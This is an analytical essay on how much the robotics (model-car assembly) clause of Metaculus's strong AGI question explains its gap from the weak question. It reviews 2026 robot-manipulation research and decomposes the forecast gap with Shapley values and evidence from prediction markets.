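Opus 5.5 also came up with methods nobody had programmed. It pushed a book to the edge of the table to get a grip on it, and used a wooden spoon to tip over a bottle it couldn't reach. When the cameras were badly calibrated, it compared where the gripper went with where it should have gone, and corrected for the difference.

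Practice helped too. On 42 harder simulated tasks for two robot arms, the model at first succeeded 26.4% of the time. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practise each task up to 48 times, telling it only whether each attempt had worked, and it saved notes and code for later attempts. Its success rate on new layouts rose to 84.1%, though the group repeated the practice five times per task and tested the best run, which inflates the figure.

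None of the 12 real tasks was assembly, and other groups found general models much weaker at tasks that require a tight fit. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts on five real tasks. In one failure, the arm carried a block to the opening of a cup, but the block was slightly out of line and wouldn't go in. A month earlier, in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the same model fully succeeded in only one of 33 trials on real robots, although the researchers never completed the official test.

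Some of this weakness came from the harness. *JustRUA* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the robot's grip readings and stopped the arm regularly so that the model could look again. These and a few other changes raised its precision score to the level of the strongest VLAs of the time. Opus 5.5 had scored only 25.3% with another group's harness, on 30 of the same 120 simulated tasks. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about what the models can do.

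The broadest study so far, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), covered 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. After studying recorded demonstrations, and with ten times the usual number of steps, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on the benchmark where Opus 5.5 had practised. That was roughly three times its score at the usual step limit. Extra steps look acceptable for the Ferrari task, since the clause sets no time limit. On real robots, though, safety constraints and mechanical limits made it hard to improve success by allowing more steps.

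They also found that the model often couldn't tell whether a step had worked, couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes, and lost track of its progress over many subtasks. A written list of finished stages would help only with the last problem.

The robot's slowness matters less. Apple's successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, and about three-quarters of that was thinking time. If each of 2,500 operations in the Ferrari build took that long, the robot would finish in about eight days.

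### When AI runs the experiments

Besides moving a robot arm directly, a general model can do the work of a robotics researcher and develop a policy, a program or network that turns sensor readings into movements. Developing one normally takes a lot of human labour, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, record whether it worked and adjust the training.

In June 2026, a group from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley handed most of that labour to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people and agents first prepare a task so that it can run unattended. The agents write a reset routine that has the robot undo its work, for instance by pulling a graphics card back out of its slot. They also write a checker that decides whether an attempt succeeded, based on a few minutes of footage of successes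 and failures that people recorded. For tying zip-ties, the checker counts a success only if two cameras both show the strap passing through the head. Hard limits on the arm's movements and grip force keep a bad attempt from breaking anything.

After that, the process runs without people. An agent reads research papers, proposes a method, edits the training code, trains a policy and runs it on the robot. It then reviews the logs and videos, works out what went wrong and revises the method. Its instructions are to continue until the policy succeeds 50 times in a row. When there are several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents share code and copy one another's best ideas. When the task was putting pins into 4 mm holes, the biggest single improvement, 10.8 percentage points, came from keeping the robot's trial-and-error learning close to human demonstrations.

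The project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* lists 99% success within eight tries on five tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins, seating a graphics card, and tying and cutting zip-ties. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99% within eight, since 0.56⁸ is about 0.01. The robot's later tries build on its earlier ones, so this comparison is rough, but the success rate on a single try could be far below 99%.

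More robots made the research faster, though not in proportion:

| Task | One robot | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inserting pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes |

The agents used much more computing to get this speed-up. The robots were also idle more of the time as the fleet grew, because the agents were reading each other's work. Faster models should reduce this idle time.

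If agents had to learn each of the Ferrari kit's 700 steps separately, and each took as long as the pins did on eight robots, the robots would need about three weeks of non-stop practice. At ten minutes of footage per step, people would need to record nearly 120 hours. Many steps are alike, so the total could be lower. An estimate of weeks supports the short-lag view, but it ignores two problems.

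One obstacle is reliability. A robot that succeeded at 99% of operations would almost never get through a whole build without a failure, and ENPIRE's 99% already includes retries. The other is that ENPIRE only works if the robot can undo what it did. It can pull out a pin or a graphics card, but it can't unstick a glued part or peel off a decal and reuse it. Agents would have to use up kits or practise in simulation, which is a poor substitute. Xiao and colleagues tested three agents on the T-shaped block task. All three solved it in simulation by writing rules for the robot, but two failed with the real block.

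The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, all of which now have stronger successors. Written notes from the pin task also helped agents learn to seat the graphics card, so know-how about training robots can carry over to a new task even when the trained policy doesn't. A system that could teach itself an unfamiliar kit in a few weeks might satisfy even the strict reading of the clause, which doesn't mention practice.

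Other groups have AI models write the control programs. In March, agents in *CaP-X* (2026) came close to human reliability on several tasks once they could run a program, see the result and rewrite it. Amazon researchers point out in *SimEX* (2026) that programs written in one go often depend on hand-made routines for seeing, planning and grasping. That dependence seems to be shrinking. Bagherieh and colleagues found that ready-made grasping routines helped weaker models, while stronger models did best without them. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a model small enough to run on a single workstation wrote some of its own control code and adapted written procedures to new objects.

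Programs can also run without pausing for a model to run. The agents in *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) keep improving such programs through trials on real robots. In *Next-Manip* (2026), a small classifier assigns the fine work to a trained policy and calls a general model when needed, which would suit the Ferrari's mix of routine screws and awkward tubing. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for precise work. Its agent wrote and revised programs during each task, and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real set-ups. The tasks included precise work and flexible objects.

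### Touch, data and hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, expects a much longer wait. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and language. But he argues that each of those successes relied on methods people had already developed for capturing the right signal. Speech software, for example, uses signal processing that telephone engineers devised to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store or replay touch.

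Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad type, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video of people working records none of their signals. He also thinks robots learn the wrong thing, because most learn to respond to each moment's sensor readings with an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

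This is the best argument for a long lag, because so much of the Ferrari work depends on feel. Still, the woman did eventually light the match, and results since the essay suggest that robots can manage with much less sense of touch than a human fingertip provides. Brooks endorsed an estimate that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to 1 to 3 cm, but ENPIRE's robots put pins into 4 mm holes using ordinary cameras and, as a crude substitute for touch, the force on the gripper's motor. Xiao and colleagues call that signal crucial for detecting slips. So Brooks seems right that robots need some sense of force, but he probably overestimates how rich it must be, at least for rigid parts.

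Better tools could replace touch for some of the kit. A screwdriver that stops at a set torque would keep the robot from over-tightening. Spark plug leads and fuel lines are harder, because the robot has to feel whether a soft tube has gone onto its pin while its own fingers block the view.

Data other than touch is also scarce. General models can learn from demonstrations, but in the GPT-6 Astra study, what the model learned transferred poorly beyond the tasks demonstrated, and recordings for real robots were often expensive or unavailable. Apple's results weaken this objection but don't remove it. Opus 5.5 needed no demonstrations for its 12 tasks, but handling cups and tools allows larger errors than handling a 1.7 mm screw.

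Robot hands have also improved slowly. Brooks points out that the two-fingered gripper dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common type, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts from 2026, he estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, and predicts that "deployable dexterity" will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

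Most of those forecasts are about products, and several are about humanoids, but the clause requires only one success, with any body. A robot could build the Ferrari in 2029 with two simple grippers without contradicting what Brooks says about hands. His estimate of 10 to 20 years for laboratory work would be a bigger obstacle if that period starts with touch recording, which researchers have barely begun.

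### Slow trials and the last 1%

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could sustain themselves without people, running the mines, factories and power plants they depend on. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median is 50 years. He bases his doubts on the history of other robots.

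Lee's main example is Starship, whose delivery robots already seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Likewise, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with people doing the rest.

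That last 1% matters for the clause because the robot has to work autonomously. A robot that needs a person to place two fuel lines fails, even if it places every other part. Rare failures are also slow to find and fix in the physical world. To show with 95% confidence that an operation fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a robot has to do it about 3,000 times without an error. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours. Testing 500 different operations this way would take 25,000 hours, or more than four months for eight robots working day and night. A hundred robots would need about ten days. These figures leave out the time spent fixing faults and starting again, but they suggest that buying more robots can remove much of the delay.

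Cotra replies that existing robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. She expects AI systems to become much better at learning new physical tasks from textbooks and a little trial and error. Asterisk's Clara Collier adds that robots could make up for a weak sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar. Lee grants that plenty of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the equipment around them.

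Cotra has the better evidence on this narrower question. In the Apple comparison, changing only the model more than doubled the success rate. But it used simulated objects that a simple gripper can mostly hold, so it doesn't settle whether a robot's hands or sense of touch would become the limit with tiny screws and soft tubes.

Much of Lee's 50 years comes from the cost, repair and manufacture of huge numbers of robots, which the clause doesn't require. Scale does constrain the future he and Cotra are discussing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in the West. Precision gear supply currently caps humanoid output at about 500,000 a year. But a Ferrari demonstration needs only one pair of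 arms, and manufacturers already sell about 570,000 robotic arms a year.

For the clause as Barnett wrote it, the evidence therefore leans towards a lag of a year or two after the cognitive clauses rather than a decade, provided that some laboratory wants to build the car. The lag could be longer mainly because the car has soft parts, a robot can't undo some of the steps, and the build must be done without human help.

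### What each view predicts for the gap

The two views differ most clearly in what should happen when forecasters expect cognitive milestones sooner. Let *a* be the number of years by which the robotics date moves earlier for each year that the cognitive dates, including the weak question's, move earlier. As long as the robotics clause is binding:

change in the gap = (1 − *a*) × years by which the cognitive dates move earlier

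If better AI quickly solves manipulation, *a* is close to 1 and the two medians move together. The gap then stays about the same, and the robotics clause accounts for only the short lag. If touch, data and hardware improve largely independently of AI progress, *a* is close to 0 and the strong median hardly moves. Good news about chatbots would then widen the gap by up to a year for each year the weak median moves earlier.

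Neither version fits the record well. If *a* is between 0 and 1, the strong median should never move further than the weak one, but since early 2025 it has moved much further, first to later dates and then to earlier ones.

The weak median is also an imperfect measure of cognitive progress, since it depends heavily on an Atari game. The latest reading, from mid-2026, came before the autumn's experiments with GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. If forecasters take those results as evidence that general models can learn to use robots, the strong median should move earlier even if the weak one does not change.

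## How can a gap between two forecasts be divided among their clauses?

A question with several clauses resolves only when a system has met the last of them, so nobody can read a clause's share of the gap straight off the two medians. If *T*₁ is the date on which AI meets the first clause, *T*₂ the date for the second, and so on, the question resolves at:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

The unified-system rule adds another date to the list, the day somebody combines all the abilities in a single system. That date could well come last, since Mollick's three passes on the weak question's tests came from three different models.

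### Why subtracting medians misleads

Suppose the strong question had only two clauses, one cognitive and one physical, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If the clauses were independent, the chance of a system meeting both by 2030 would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The median date for meeting both would therefore be later than 2030, even though the median for each clause is 2030. The chance of meeting both would reach 50% when each clause had reached about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. With four independent clauses, each would have to reach about 84%.

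So the later part of each clause's curve matters more than its median. A clause with an early median can still delay the whole question if it has a fair chance of taking very long. The two-hour Turing test could be such a clause, because a model might pass it next year, or nobody might enter one for a decade.

Subtraction can also mislead a single forecaster whose views are perfectly consistent. Suppose this person thinks three futures are equally likely:

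| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question resolves | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | 2027 |
| Strong question resolves | 2033 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Delay between them | 7 years | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

The medians are four years apart, while the median delay is one year. Both figures are correct, but Metaculus readers usually calculate the gap as the difference between the medians.

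Something similar may have happened on Metaculus. The post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared a weak AGI median of April 2026 with a strong AGI median of January 2031, 57 months later. At the time, the median forecast for the delay between weak AGI and superintelligent AI was only 25.8 months. The post treats "superintelligent AI" as the system in the strong question. If superintelligent AI is a harder target, the delay should have been longer than 57 months, which makes the discrepancy larger.

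One commenter pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so the numbers could disagree even if the same people had answered all three questions consistently. Others suggested that different people had answered, or that some had forgotten to update their forecasts. All three explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the medians alone which are right.

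### A worked example

Take three other equally likely futures, this time with separate dates for the weak question's tests, the strong question's cognitive clauses and the robotics clause:

| | Weak tests | Cognitive clauses | Robotics clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Future 2 | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Future 3 | 2029 | 2034 | 2030 |

Assume for now that any system that meets the cognitive clauses also passes the weak tests. There are then four possible questions, depending on which clauses the author includes, and each resolves at the latest of its dates:

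| Clauses included | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests only (the weak question) | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Weak tests and cognitive clauses | 2027 | 2029 | 2034 | 2029 |
| Weak tests and robotics clause | 2029 | 2031 | 2030 | 2030 |
| All of them (the strong question) | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | 2031 |

The weak forecast has a median of 2027 and the strong forecast a median of 2031, a gap of four years. Dropping the robotics clause from the strong question moves its median from 2031 to 2029, so robotics accounts for two of those years. But adding the clause to the weak tests moves their median from 2027 to 2030, so by that measure robotics accounts for three.

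The answers differ because the delays overlap. Researchers work on the cognitive clauses while a robot is still learning to build the car, so some of the delay would occur even without the robotics clauses. Neither method gives shares that add up to the four-year gap. Dropping each set of clauses in turn gives two years for robotics and one for cognition, a total of three. Adding each set separately to the weak tests gives three years for robotics and two for cognition, a total of five.

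The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1951, is a standard way round this. He wanted to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, notes how much each one changes the total, and averages the results over every possible order. With two sets of clauses there are only two orders:

| Order of adding | Years due to robotics | Years due to cognition |
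|---|---|---|
| Cognitive clauses, then robotics | 2 | 2 |
| Robotics, then cognitive clauses | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The shares now add up to four years, and a clause that never changes the median in any order gets a share of zero. The Shapley value is only a convention for dividing the overlap. For estimating how much earlier the strong question would resolve without the car requirement, the relevant figure is two years.

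The split also depends on how finely the clauses are divided. The example treats the cognitive clauses as a single block. If it counted them as three clauses, each with the block's dates, robotics would come first in only a quarter of the orders, and its share would fall to 2.25 years. In practice this matters little, because models have already met the MMLU clause and could probably meet the APPS clause. Those two would get roughly zero, and the adversarial Turing test would get the whole cognitive share.

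Using averages instead of medians would change the result more. The difference between two averages equals the average difference, and in the example the average gap is also four years. But robotics and cognition would then get two years each, because the average takes full account of how late the cognitive clauses are met in Future 3. The strong median would be 2031 whether they were met in 2034 or 2094.

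The assumption that passing the strong question's tests means passing the weak ones is only roughly true, since *Montezuma's Revenge* appears only in the weak question. Suppose that in Future 2 nobody completes the required run of that game until 2032. The weak median moves to 2029 and the strong median stays at 2031, so the gap shrinks to two years. Adding all the strong question's clauses to the weak tests would give a median of 2032, three years later than the weak median. Removing the game then brings the median back to 2031. The two-year gap is therefore three years from the harder tests minus one year from removing the game, and a split between only robotics and cognition would not show that subtraction.

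### When the clauses depend on each other

Swapping the robotics dates in Futures 2 and 3 of the original example shows the effect of correlation. Robotics now arrives in 2030 in Future 2 and in 2031 in Future 3. Each clause still has the same three possible dates, but a later cognitive date now always comes with a later robotics date.

| | Original example | Robotics and cognition in step |
|---|---|---|
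| Strong median | 2031 | 2030 |
| Gap | 4 years | 3 years |
| Saved by dropping the robotics clause | 2 years | 1 year |
| Caused by adding it to the weak tests | 3 years | 3 years |
| Shapley share of robotics | 2.5 years | 2 years |

The gap shrinks by a year, and dropping the car requirement brings the date forward by only half as much, although nobody has changed their forecast for any single clause. Dividing the gap therefore requires both a forecast for each clause and an estimate of how closely the clauses' dates move together. That estimate depends mostly on whether better general AI also makes robots more skilful.

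Suppose that a robot always builds the car exactly one year after AI meets the cognitive clauses. Robotics is then always the last clause to be met, but dropping it makes the strong question resolve only one year earlier. So the fact that the robotics clause will be met last doesn't mean that it causes most of the gap.

The Shapley value is easy to calculate when one set of clauses always comes last. If the cognitive clauses alone would delay the weak median by *c* years, and the robotics clause alone by a longer *r* years, the gap is *r* and the robotics share is:

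*r* − *c*/2

The two clauses share the first *c* years equally, and robotics gets the rest. Here *c* is 2 and *r* is 3, so robotics gets two of the three years.

### Parts of the gap that belong to no clause

Even a perfect model of the clauses would not explain the whole gap, because the two medians also depend on who makes the forecasts and when. Two forecasts by other groups show how much the choice of forecasters can matter.

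As Hadshar describes, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" who had a record of accurate predictions on shorter-range questions. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on knowledge questions and APPS interview problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is close to the strong question, but with the Atari game in place of the car.

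Hadshar considers these criteria harder than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's. Metaculus forecast 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one, so a similar crowd should have chosen a date in between. But the superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The difference between the crowds was evidently much larger than any effect of the robotics clause, because otherwise the comparison would mean that adding the clause makes a question resolve 6 to 20 years earlier.

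In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, also used a definition with no physical task. The system had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The group gave this a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, so its median was probably around 2040. That is about the same as the strong question's median three months earlier, even though only the strong question required a robot.

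Forecasters on the two Metaculus questions are presumably more alike than these groups, but each median may depend mostly on a small share of them. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, with the *n*th-oldest standing forecast weighted in proportion to *e*^√*n*. If 1,800 forecasts are standing, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight, and the newest 190 carry about 90%. The people who updated their forecasts on the weak question last week may not be the same people who updated their forecasts on the strong one.

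New forecasters therefore have a strong effect on the median. In early 2025, Metaculus showed 1,499 forecasters on the strong question. That October, the listing on Anthony Aguirre's page showed about 1,800, and the median date was more than three years later than before. If the roughly 300 newcomers had made the most recent forecasts, those forecasts would have carried nearly all the weight, and the median could have moved that far without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

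Old forecasts can also distort the gap. In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, Metaculus acknowledges that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for confirming them. By default, it also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime. Both questions opened in 2020, and for much of 2025 Metaculus listed both as closing around 2200, so a forecast could stand for about 18 years before being withdrawn. The strong question's newer closing date of 2080 cuts that to about six years for its forecasts.

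Suppose news convinces everyone that both questions will resolve two years earlier than they thought. If everyone updates their forecast on the weak question, but forecasts carrying half the weight on the strong question aren't updated, the gap widens by about a year until they are. On a busy question this shouldn't last, because a couple of hundred updates are enough to outweigh the old forecasts. Stale forecasts therefore explain short swings in the gap better than its persistence since 2022.

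Long upper tails can have a more lasting effect. Forecasters may leave some probability for a war, a ban on powerful AI, or tests that nobody ever runs. If they all added a new 10% chance that something like this would stop both questions from ever resolving, each median would move to the date when the old curve reached 55.6% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). On the mid-2026 curves, that is about half a year later for the weak question and 1.3 years later for the strong one, whose curve is much wider. Adding the same 10% chance to both questions would therefore widen the gap by about ten months.

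That estimate spreads the probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, so it is probably a little high. Some forecasters do seem to have very long delays in mind, though. At one point, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 29.9 months and an upper quartile of ten years, with 12.1% on more than 50 years. Doubts about any one test seem unlikely to explain so long a delay.

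Such tails affect averages even more than medians. Manifold's copy of the strong question showed an expected date of 2036, later than any Metaculus median for that question since early 2023. The Manifold market had only 23 traders, so the difference in crowds may also explain part of the later date.

### Asking the same people twice

The most direct way to measure the robotics share would be to ask the same people, on the same day, to forecast the strong question with and without the robotics clause. This would remove the effects of different crowds and stale forecasts, and the difference between the two medians would show how much earlier they expect the question to resolve without the car. The Shapley split would also need forecasts for the weak tests alone and for the weak tests plus the car. The four medians would then replace those in the worked example with real numbers.

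Metaculus already has question groups, which put related questions on one page, where forecasters can easily see if their answers contradict each other. Forecasters can skip questions in a group, so the analysis would have to include only those who answered all four. The site also has conditional pairs, which ask how likely one event is if another does or doesn't happen. One pair could ask whether a robot will build the Ferrari by 2032 if an AI system passes the two-hour Turing test by 2030, and if none does. Comparing the two answers would show how strongly forecasters think the clauses depend on each other.

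I found no published forecast that compares the strong question with and without the car requirement. The 2022 tournament came closest, but it only included a version without the car.

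## What do forecasts of the separate parts suggest?

Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold host forecasts for individual clauses of the strong question, or for similar tasks. Different people made these forecasts at different times, and some come from only a few people, so they give at best a rough idea of which clause forecasters expect to be met last.

### Robots that build things

This table sets the robotics forecasts beside the nearest available strong median:

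| Task | Date of reading | Forecasters | Median (quartiles) | Strong median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a kindergartner at LEGO | December 2024 | 214 | September 2026 (June 2024 to March 2030) | April 2030 |
| Matching a kindergartner at LEGO | Autumn 2025 | 219 | March 2027 (April 2025 to January 2030) | June 2033 |
| Reliable, general household robot | Autumn 2025 | 53 | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | June 2033 |
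| Robot on sale that can change a baby | Autumn 2025 | 18 | July 2041 | June 2033 |
| Humanoid building a new LEGO set of over 5,000 pieces | March 2026 | 4 | mid-2029 (early 2028 to end of 2034) | August 2032 |
| Robots on sale that can build a personal computer | June 2026 | 19 | August 2030 | November 2030 |

Building a personal computer is the task most like assembling the car. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030, only three months before the latest strong median. A desktop computer has around a dozen main parts, most of its connectors fit only one way round, and nothing needs glue, so building one is a far shorter job than the Ferrari's 112 stages. But the computer question requires a robot that is on sale, while a single success by any machine in any laboratory is enough for the Ferrari. If these differences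 roughly cancel, forecasters expect robots to be ready for the car at about the time they expect the strong question to resolve. We would expect this if the robotics clause were usually the last to be met, but the computer forecast comes from only 19 people.

Forecasters expect a much earlier date for the LEGO task, which is easier because the standard is a young child. Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* had a median of September 2026 in December 2024, and by the following autumn the median had moved six months later. The lower quartile that autumn was April 2025, so forecasters were putting a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed without the question resolving. Some may have thought that a qualifying robot existed and nobody had noticed, but many of the forecasts were probably old, since only five people had joined since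 December 2024.

Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece*, the market on the large LEGO set, is stricter than the robotics clause. The robot has to be a humanoid, the set has to be previously unreleased, and the robot must read the printed manual and finish in one continuous attempt, without a person stepping in or programming it for that set. The market's creator notes that most humanoids run for only about two hours, so battery life could matter. The set also has over ten times as many pieces as the Ferrari. But it has no screws, glue or tubing, so it would be a good test of following instructions and a poor test of delicate handwork.

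Manifold's headline date for this market is June 2034, but that is an average, which a few very late years pull upwards. The traders' yearly odds add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so the median is around the middle of 2029, three years before the strong median at the time. If the traders were right, a robot able to handle an unfamiliar kit would arrive well before the strong question resolves, and something else would be delaying its resolution. This is weak evidence, because the market had only four traders and one of them could have set most of the odds.

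Forecasts for the other two tasks suggest that factors other than dexterity can shift a date by years. The question about changing a baby, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), requires the robot to be safe and on sale to the public, and its median was nine years later than the household robot's. On Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, one trader argued that makers will rent their robots to businesses first, and that homes may wait decades until that market is full. These safety and commercial obstacles would not stop a laboratory from building one model Ferrari.

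### The two-hour Turing test

The adversarial Turing test is the only cognitive clause that could plausibly come later than the car, so a forecast of that test is close to a forecast of the strong question without its robot. One such forecast is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which 175 people had answered by October 2025. The listings on the page of Anthony Aguirre's weak question give the other two medians for 30 October 2025, so all three come from the same day:

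| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | | 17 October 2027 | |
| Long adversarial Turing test | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 |
| Strong question | 13 October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |

The median forecasts for weak and strong AGI were 5.7 years apart. The forecast for the Turing test was 1.6 years later than the weak median and 4.1 years earlier than the strong one. If the Turing test is a fair proxy for all the cognitive requirements, removing the robotics requirement would have moved the strong forecast 4.1 years earlier, which is 72% of the gap.

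That is the best evidence for a large robotics share, but the curves give a more mixed picture than the medians. By June 2033 the forecasters gave the strong question a 50% chance of still being open. Drawing a straight line between the Turing test's median and its upper quartile gives a chance of about 73% that a system has passed the test by then, and 27% that none has. If both groups of forecasters agreed and had the same test in mind, the 50% would split like this:

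- 27 points for futures in which no system has passed the Turing test, whether or not a robot has built the car
- 23 points for futures in which a system has passed it but something else is missing, most likely the car

In more than half of the futures where the strong question is still open at its median date, the Turing test is still open too, so the robotics requirement would be the only obstacle in fewer than half. Removing that requirement still moves the median a long way, even though both it and the Turing test cause the delay in many of the slow futures.

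Two other Turing test forecasts from that autumn are harder to fit in. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) concerns a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. On that question, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%, while the curve for the long adversarial test implies only about 54% by the same date. The tests differ, and the bet's conversations are plain typed chat. But a Manifold trader also pointed out that the organisers of the bet seem committed to holding a test in 2029, whereas nobody has promised to hold the strong question's version. Some of the 31-point gap may therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will stage that test, rather than how hard it is to pass.

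The other is a question about how many years will pass between the "silver" Turing test and AGI, with a median forecast of 1.33 years from 41 forecasters. If "AGI" there means the system defined in the strong AGI question, these forecasters expected a much shorter wait than the gap between the weak and strong AGI medians suggests. However, the group was small, and the median forecast of a delay can differ from the gap between two median dates.

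### Why Manifold's dates point the other way

Manifold has a market on a similar Turing test and a separate copy, or mirror, of the whole strong question. Taken at face value, they leave the robotics clause no share at all. These are the expected years in stored copies:

| Date of copy | Turing test market | Mirror of the strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | | 2036.04 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 2032 | 2036.04 |
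| 7 March 2026 | 2036 and 2038, in two copies | |
| 18 April 2026 | | 2036.38 |
| 9 May 2026 | 2046 | |

By the spring of 2026, forecasts put the Turing test alone at 2036 or later and the strong AGI question, which requires both such a test and a robot, at 2036. At least one of these markets is a poor guide, because a question that requires a Turing test can't be expected to resolve ten years before a comparable test is passed. The two dates therefore don't establish that the robotics requirement adds no time.

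The mirror has only 23 traders. Its expected year was the same to two decimal places in April and December 2025, while the Metaculus median moved roughly three years later, so nobody was trading on the news. The expected year is also an average over a range that runs to 2100, which makes it sensitive to small probabilities of very late dates. Moving 5% of the probability from 2030 to 2100 would make the expected year three and a half years later but might hardly change the median.

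The Turing test market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, has about 1,100 traders, so thin trading is not its main problem. Its headline year is also an average. A trader noticed that the headline was 2031 although the odds for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The last option, 2049, also covers every later date. To get an average of 2046, with the rest of the probability centred on 2030, traders would have to put about 84% on that option. It's hard to believe they thought it so likely that AI would be unable to hold a convincing conversation for the next 23 years.

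The traders' comments suggest what they were doubting. One asked when the tests were planned, and another replied that none were. In the copy of 7 March 2026, a third had just sold because the market seemed to require somebody to stage the test and somebody to build a leading model that would pass itself off as human, which is contrary to how developers train their models. That would delay the date by years for reasons unrelated to ability. In the same month as the 2046 figure, traders made a very different forecast in a market with no such requirement. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* has expert interviewers put the same exam questions to a machine and three graduate students for two hours, and its 32 traders gave a 74% chance of success before 2030.

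The Manifold dates are weak evidence against robotics explaining part of the gap, but they do support the narrower claim that a Turing test nobody wants to run could delay resolution of the strong question for years after the ability exists, even if the question had no robotics requirement.

### What forecasters say is holding the questions back

Forecasters rarely mention the robotics requirement when they explain their forecasts. Metaculus users can post "key factors" under a question and vote on how strong they are. In Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the strong question from 26 February 2026, the top eight included a Chinese war with Taiwan (83 votes), strong American regulation (50 votes), AI companies losing their funding (14 votes) and agents that can reliably complete long chains of steps. None of the eight mentioned robots. These factors would fit almost any question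 about powerful AI, which suggests that many people were forecasting AGI in general and paying little attention to the question's four tests.

By contrast, forecasters do consider robotics on the personal computer question, which asks about a robot. They expect the need for millimetre precision with several components at once to delay the date. They expect standardised parts, and robot models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released in April 2026, to bring it forward.

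*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the strong question's definition "overly stringent" because it includes robotics, which lags behind. The review doesn't estimate how many years the robotics requirement adds. It also wrongly describes the 2022 forecasting tournament as using the same definition as Metaculus, when the tournament had *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model-car task.

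The written reasons from that tournament are useful because its question had no robotics requirement. As Hadshar records, one team said that its question "would be easier to accomplish than the Metaculus 'AGI' question" and that Metaculus forecasters would presumably give it an earlier date. The team still expected it later, because it thought Metaculus forecasters underestimated how hard it is for one system to do several different things well. Another team expected the knowledge and programming criteria to be met first and worried about one system meeting all the criteria. A third thought that researchers would never aim for exactly these four abilities, so they might not appear together until a much better system happened to have them all. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120.

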